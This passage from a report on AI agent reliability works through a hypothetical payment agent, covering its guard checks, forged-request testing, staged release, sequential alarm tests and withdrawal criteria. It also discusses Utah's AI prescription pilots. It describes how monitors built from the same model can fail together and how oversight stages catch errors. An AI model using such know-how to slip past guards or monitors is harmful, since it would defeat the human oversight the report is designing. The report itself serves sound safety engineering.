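Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet estimate the inputs reliably for language model agents, and that a model used in several layers could make all of those layers fail at once. They describe the formulas as a target for certification that companies could not yet use as certificates.

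Bensalem and colleagues' best idea is to check each condition when the necessary information becomes available. For example, the payment company should compare the account number with the verified record just before it sends the money, because the record may have changed since the agent made its plan. Their claim that every agent needs three layers is less convincing. They count a single component as three hidden layers if it makes the checks in stages, which makes the claim hard to refute, and a payment agent has no moving parts for the functional layer to supervise.

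### Designing the payment guard

If people handle the disputed invoices, the agent makes 13.5 harmful payments a year on the rest. To limit these to 0.1 a year, the guard may miss at most 0.74% of them.

Suppose the company considers using two language models as the guard, and each misses 5% of harmful payments in tests. The result depends almost entirely on how many of those misses they share:

| Share of misses that are shared | Both models miss | Harmful payments a year |
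|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.7% | 0.09 |
| 20% | 1.2% | 0.16 |
| 50% | 2.6% | 0.35 |
| 100% | 5% | 0.68 |

The guard meets the target only if the models share no more than about 11% of their misses. An overlap that low would be good even for separate gas detectors, and the available evidence gives no reason to expect it from language models.

A better design uses different checks for different tasks and allows each class 0.05 harmful payments a year, half the total limit of 0.1. Routine invoices would produce 4.5 harmful payments a year without checks, so their checks may miss at most 1.1% of them. Ordinary code can refuse a payment if the account doesn't match the verified record, the company has already paid the invoice, or the amount exceeds the order. The company should run these rules on a large sample of harmful payments to find which kinds they miss.

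Without checks, changes of bank details would produce nine harmful payments a year, so the checks may miss at most 0.56% of them. If a clerk phones the supplier about each of the 900 requests and wrongly accepts 2% of the bad ones, 0.18 harmful payments a year remain, which is too many. The company can add a language model that reads each request for signs of fraud. This model may miss up to 28% of the bad requests that the clerk accepts. If it misses 5% of bad requests overall, its miss rate can be more than five times as high on those the clerk accepts, so the design allows considerable dependence between the two checks' errors.

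The company can avoid estimating the dependence by testing the clerk and the model together. About 540 forged requests, mixed into normal work, would support the 0.56% limit with 95% confidence if none got past both. The guard must also hold a payment when one of its checks is unavailable. If the model timed out on 1% of payments and the guard released them anyway, those payments would lose the model's part of the protection.

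The disputed invoices still carry risk after staff take them over. If staff wrongly pay one dispute in 100, they make one harmful payment a year, ten times the limit for all the agent's work. The company should count these payments too, and set a separate target for disputes based on how well its staff handle them.

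## Releasing in stages and renewing the evidence

The test with 540 forged requests would show how well one clerk and one model, with one set of instructions, caught forgeries at the time. If the developer replaced the model a month later, the company would no longer know how often its guard missed forgeries. A reliability claim therefore needs an expiry date and a list of changes that would invalidate it sooner.

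### What makes a claim expire

Zhao distinguishes changes to the service, to the way people use it, and to the procedure that judges its results. The service includes the model, the system prompt (standing instructions given to the model with every task), the filters, and the rules that route requests. Zhao cites a study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou that found substantial differences between versions of ChatGPT tested months apart.

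An owner who rents a model over the internet may not notice such a change. The payment company should ask for a fixed version and run a small set of familiar payments every day. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* lists errors on "sentinel" cases like these among the signs of drift.

The agent's success can also change how people use it. Staff who have seen it handle hundreds of invoices correctly may start to send it disputes they used to keep, or label a dispute as routine to save time. Mislabelled disputes would look like routine payments in the records, but a clerk could check for them by relabelling a random sample of payments each month without seeing the original labels. Even a small shift matters, because the average chance of a harmful payment more than tripled when disputes rose from 1% to 5% of the work.

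### Full and partial retests

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends documenting every change and retesting the parts it affects. Those parts can be hard to identify. A cautious rule is to assume that a change to anything the model uses on every task affects every task class.

| Change | What the company should retest |
|---|---|
| New model version | The agent on every task class, and the guard on the new agent's mistakes |
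| New system prompt or sampling settings | The same |
| Change to a tool that only one task class uses | That class, and a small sample of the others |
| New rule in the guard | The guard, on saved payments |
| New kind of task | The new class |
| New definition of failure, or a new judge | Nothing, but it should rescore the saved runs |
| New mix of the same tasks | Nothing, but it should recalculate the overall rate |

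A company that edits its prompt every week could not practically run a full retest after each edit, but it could collect the edits and release them together every few months. Zhao similarly suggests light monitoring between full test campaigns. An agent that rewrites its own instructions is harder to manage, because *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* treats each change such an agent keeps as a new version that must qualify again.

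Some of the old evidence still applies when the model is replaced. The hazard analysis, the operational profile and the tolerable frequency of harm do not depend on the model. The test payments can be reused if the new model was not trained on them. The guard's results on forged requests remain valid if the guard has not changed, but its miss rate on the old agent's mistakes does not carry over, because the new agent may make different ones.

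The old agent's failure rate is only a reason to expect a similar rate from the new one. An assessor can use that expectation as a prior belief, which may reduce the number of tests needed. But a model that is better overall can still be worse at particular tasks, as Milletarì and Kundu's banking results suggest. The company should therefore run both versions on the same payments and examine every payment that only the new one gets wrong.

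### The Utah acne pilot

Staged release lets an owner collect evidence on real tasks while people still catch most of the failures. In a one-year pilot in Utah that ends in October 2027, an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports three stages of physician review:

1. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out.
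2. The system issues prescriptions itself, and a doctor reviews them afterwards, up to the 500th patient.
3. A doctor reviews a weekly sample.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the second stage as "covering 500 patients", which could mean 600 in total.

If no failure occurs, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3% after 100 patients and below 0.6% after 500 (0.5% after 600). These limits come from applying the zero-failure formula to the size of each stage, not from Nolla or the state. They assume that the doctors notice every failure and that later patients resemble the early ones.

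Whether 0.6% is low enough depends on what goes wrong. It would allow up to 60 failures among 10,000 patients, which may be tolerable if a failure means a cream that irritates the skin until the patient stops using it. The pilot limits harm by excluding oral medicines and severe acne, and the system can choose only from preapproved treatments. But the system might still mistake a skin cancer for acne, or prescribe a retinoid cream to someone who is pregnant, if its list includes such creams. To show that serious errors affect fewer than one patient in 10,000, the pilot would need to treat about 30,000 patients without a serious error.

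A fixed rule protects better against rare, serious errors. Another Utah pilot, run by the company Legion, renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Legion's system must hand the case over to a clinician at once if it detects pregnancy, suicidality or signs of mania.

The second stage also begins with little evidence. A failure rate of 3%, the upper limit after a first stage with no failures, would produce about 12 failures among the next 400 patients, and each wrong prescription would go out before a doctor saw it. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that doctors review the prescriptions daily in this stage. Catching an error a day late does little damage when the agent prescribes a cream, but could be too late when an agent makes a payment.

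Sampling delays detection further. If the weekly sample covered a tenth of prescriptions, an average of ten failures would have occurred by the time a doctor saw one.

### Agreement with a doctor

A perfect record is unlikely if every disagreement between a clinician and the system counts as a failure. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. At exactly 96%, the chance of seeing 100 patients without a disagreement is 1.7%.

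Doctors also disagree with one another, so a doctor's disagreement with the AI does not prove the AI wrong. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asks companies to compare the AI's rate of disagreement with doctors against a measured rate of disagreement between humans. It also expects them to publish the results that allowed each move to a new stage.

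In Legion's pilot, doctors review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go to the pharmacy, and the AI passes this stage only if they agree with it on more than 98%. They review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions have gone to the pharmacy, and must agree on more than 99% for the AI to pass. These thresholds apply to the observed rates, and the true rate of disagreement could be higher. A system that passes the first stage with four disagreements could have a true disagreement rate of up to 3.6%, at 95% confidence. If it passes the second with nine, the upper limit is about 1.6%.

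Doctronic runs a broader pilot that renews about 190 common medicines. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) explains that doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines beforehand and the next 1,000 afterwards. Reviewing each group separately is sensible because a good record with asthma inhalers is weak evidence about diabetes drugs. It is also slow. Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. If the medicines formed ten groups, the average group would have had 232 requests, too few to finish the first stage.

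According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, in the first five months doctors agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. Doctronic has publicly reported 97%. Both figures are below Legion's 98% threshold, although the medicines differ. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and the state has started an independent review.

A single dangerous renewal should weigh more than twenty disagreements about paperwork, so a threshold for agreement should come with one for severity. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update after about three months, reports disagreements ranging from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk".

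### Stages for the payment agent

The payment company can't use staged release to prove its final target. The target allows 0.05 harmful payments a year on 9,000 routine invoices, or one in 180,000. Proving this from real payments alone would take 540,000 payments without a failure, or 60 years.

The company can use the stages to check the assumptions behind its design. It assumed that the agent, without checks, makes a harmful payment on 0.05% of routine invoices. If a clerk examines the first 1,000 before any money leaves, the expected number of harmful payments is 0.5. If the clerk finds three or more, the company should stop and revise its estimate, because that would happen only 1.4% of the time if the assumption were right.

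Each task class should move through the stages separately. The company could let the agent pay routine invoices below €500 while a clerk still approves everything else. A clerk should review the small payments the same day, when the bank may still be able to recall the money.

### Turning incidents into rates

Twelve blocked payments in a month could be a good or bad sign, depending on how many payments the agent handled. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* illustrates this with 479 occasions on which test cars in California left autonomous mode. The cars' four manufacturers rank in a different order by number of events than by events per mile. The payment company therefore needs to record how many payments of each class the agent handles under each version of the model, prompt and tools.

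Incidents also tend to cluster, which makes chance changes look like trends. Waymo's rate of these events seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but its monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. Once the analysis allowed for this extra variation, the decline was indistinguishable from no change. Twelve payments sent to one wrongly saved account number would form a similar cluster.

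The company should count all the agent's attempts at harmful payments, because the ones that get past the guard are too rare to monitor. At the target of 0.1 a year, it would wait ten years on average for the first. It expects 13.5 attempts a year once people handle the disputes.

Fewer blocked attempts could mean that the agent has improved or that the guard has started to miss more. To tell the difference, the company can mix a few forged requests into each month's work and check that the guard still stops them.

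### Tests that allow constant checking

A company that checks its figures every week has many chances to get a false alarm. If it applies an ordinary significance test with a 5% false-alarm rate 50 times to accumulating data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about one in three.

Sequential tests solve this problem. Abraham Wald published the best-known one in 1945. To find out whether the agent's rate of harmful attempts has doubled from 13.5 in 9,900 payments, the company keeps a running score:

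- Start at 1.
- Multiply by 2 after each harmful attempt.
- Multiply by 0.9986 after each harmless payment.
- Raise the alarm if the score reaches 20.

The two multipliers compare how likely each result is under the doubled rate with how likely it is under the assumed rate. If the assumed rate is correct, the expected score stays at 1, and a theorem by Jean Ville shows that the score has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This limit holds however often the company checks the score and whenever it stops.

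In a month with 825 payments, the expected number of harmful attempts is 1.1. Five would bring the score to about 10, and six would take it past 20. If the true rate doubled, the alarm would take about seven months on average to trigger, while a fivefold increase would trigger it in about five weeks.

Bhardwaj and colleagues use a test from the same family to certify groups of agents. They point out that the test does not assume that results are independent, only that the chance of failure on each task, given everything that happened before, is no higher than the stated limit. In their evaluation, the false positive rate never exceeded 4.71%.

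A long good record makes the test slower to detect a rise in the rate. After a typical year at the assumed rate, the score would be about 0.016, and if the rate then doubled, the test would take well over a year to detect it. The company could start a new test every quarter and expect at most one false alarm in five years, but a quarterly test would usually miss a mere doubling. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* advises choosing a method according to how serious false alarms and late detection would be. For the payment agent, a large, sudden increase is the more urgent danger, so running a quarterly test alongside the long one seems worthwhile.

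### When one update reaches every user

At the target rate, 50,000 companies would make 5,000 harmful payments a year, or about 14 a day if their failures are independent. Banks could probably handle that many recall requests.

Now suppose the agents normally make no harmful payments, but once every ten years a faulty update causes one at every company on the same day. Each company still averages 0.1 harmful payments a year and meets its target, but the banks receive 50,000 recall requests at once and many suppliers have to wait to be paid. A guard that uses the same model may also fail that day.

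The developer therefore needs another limit, on the harm that one update can do before somebody stops it:

harm = users × tasks per user per day × failure probability × days until someone stops it

If an update makes 1% of payments harmful, each company makes 27 payments a day, and the developer takes two days to withdraw the update, the result is 27,000 harmful payments. Releasing the update to 1% of the companies first would have reduced the total to 270.

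Those 500 companies would also produce evidence quickly, at about 13,500 payments a day. But a supplier may take weeks to notice a missing payment, so the developer has to wait at least that long before counting the payments as successes. The first companies should resemble the rest, or the update may fail later on a kind of invoice that the first companies don't receive.

### Withdrawing permission from a task class

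The company should decide before release what would make it withdraw a task class from the agent. Reasonable conditions include:

- A harmful payment gets past the guard, and nobody has found the cause.
- The sequential test raises an alarm.
- The guard misses a forged request that it caught in earlier tests.
- The model, prompt or a tool changes without a retest.
- The mix of tasks moves outside the range that the assessor considered.
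- Reviewers fall so far behind that the company no longer knows the failure rate.

Withdrawal can mean returning the agent to an earlier stage instead of switching it off. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Division of Professional Licensing refused because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, but said the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The payment company could likewise return a task class to the stage in which a clerk approves every payment. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products* asks applicants to plan for such a step back if their results worsen.

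This works only if the reviewers can catch these failures. If a new kind of forged letter has fooled both the agent and the clerks, the company should no longer change bank details in response to letters.

After a repair, the agent should pass the tests again, including new cases like the one that failed, before it resumes work on that task class. The company also has to keep enough trained staff to take the work back. Routine invoices alone come to about 36 each working day, and a company with no one left to process them will be under pressure to leave a failing agent running.
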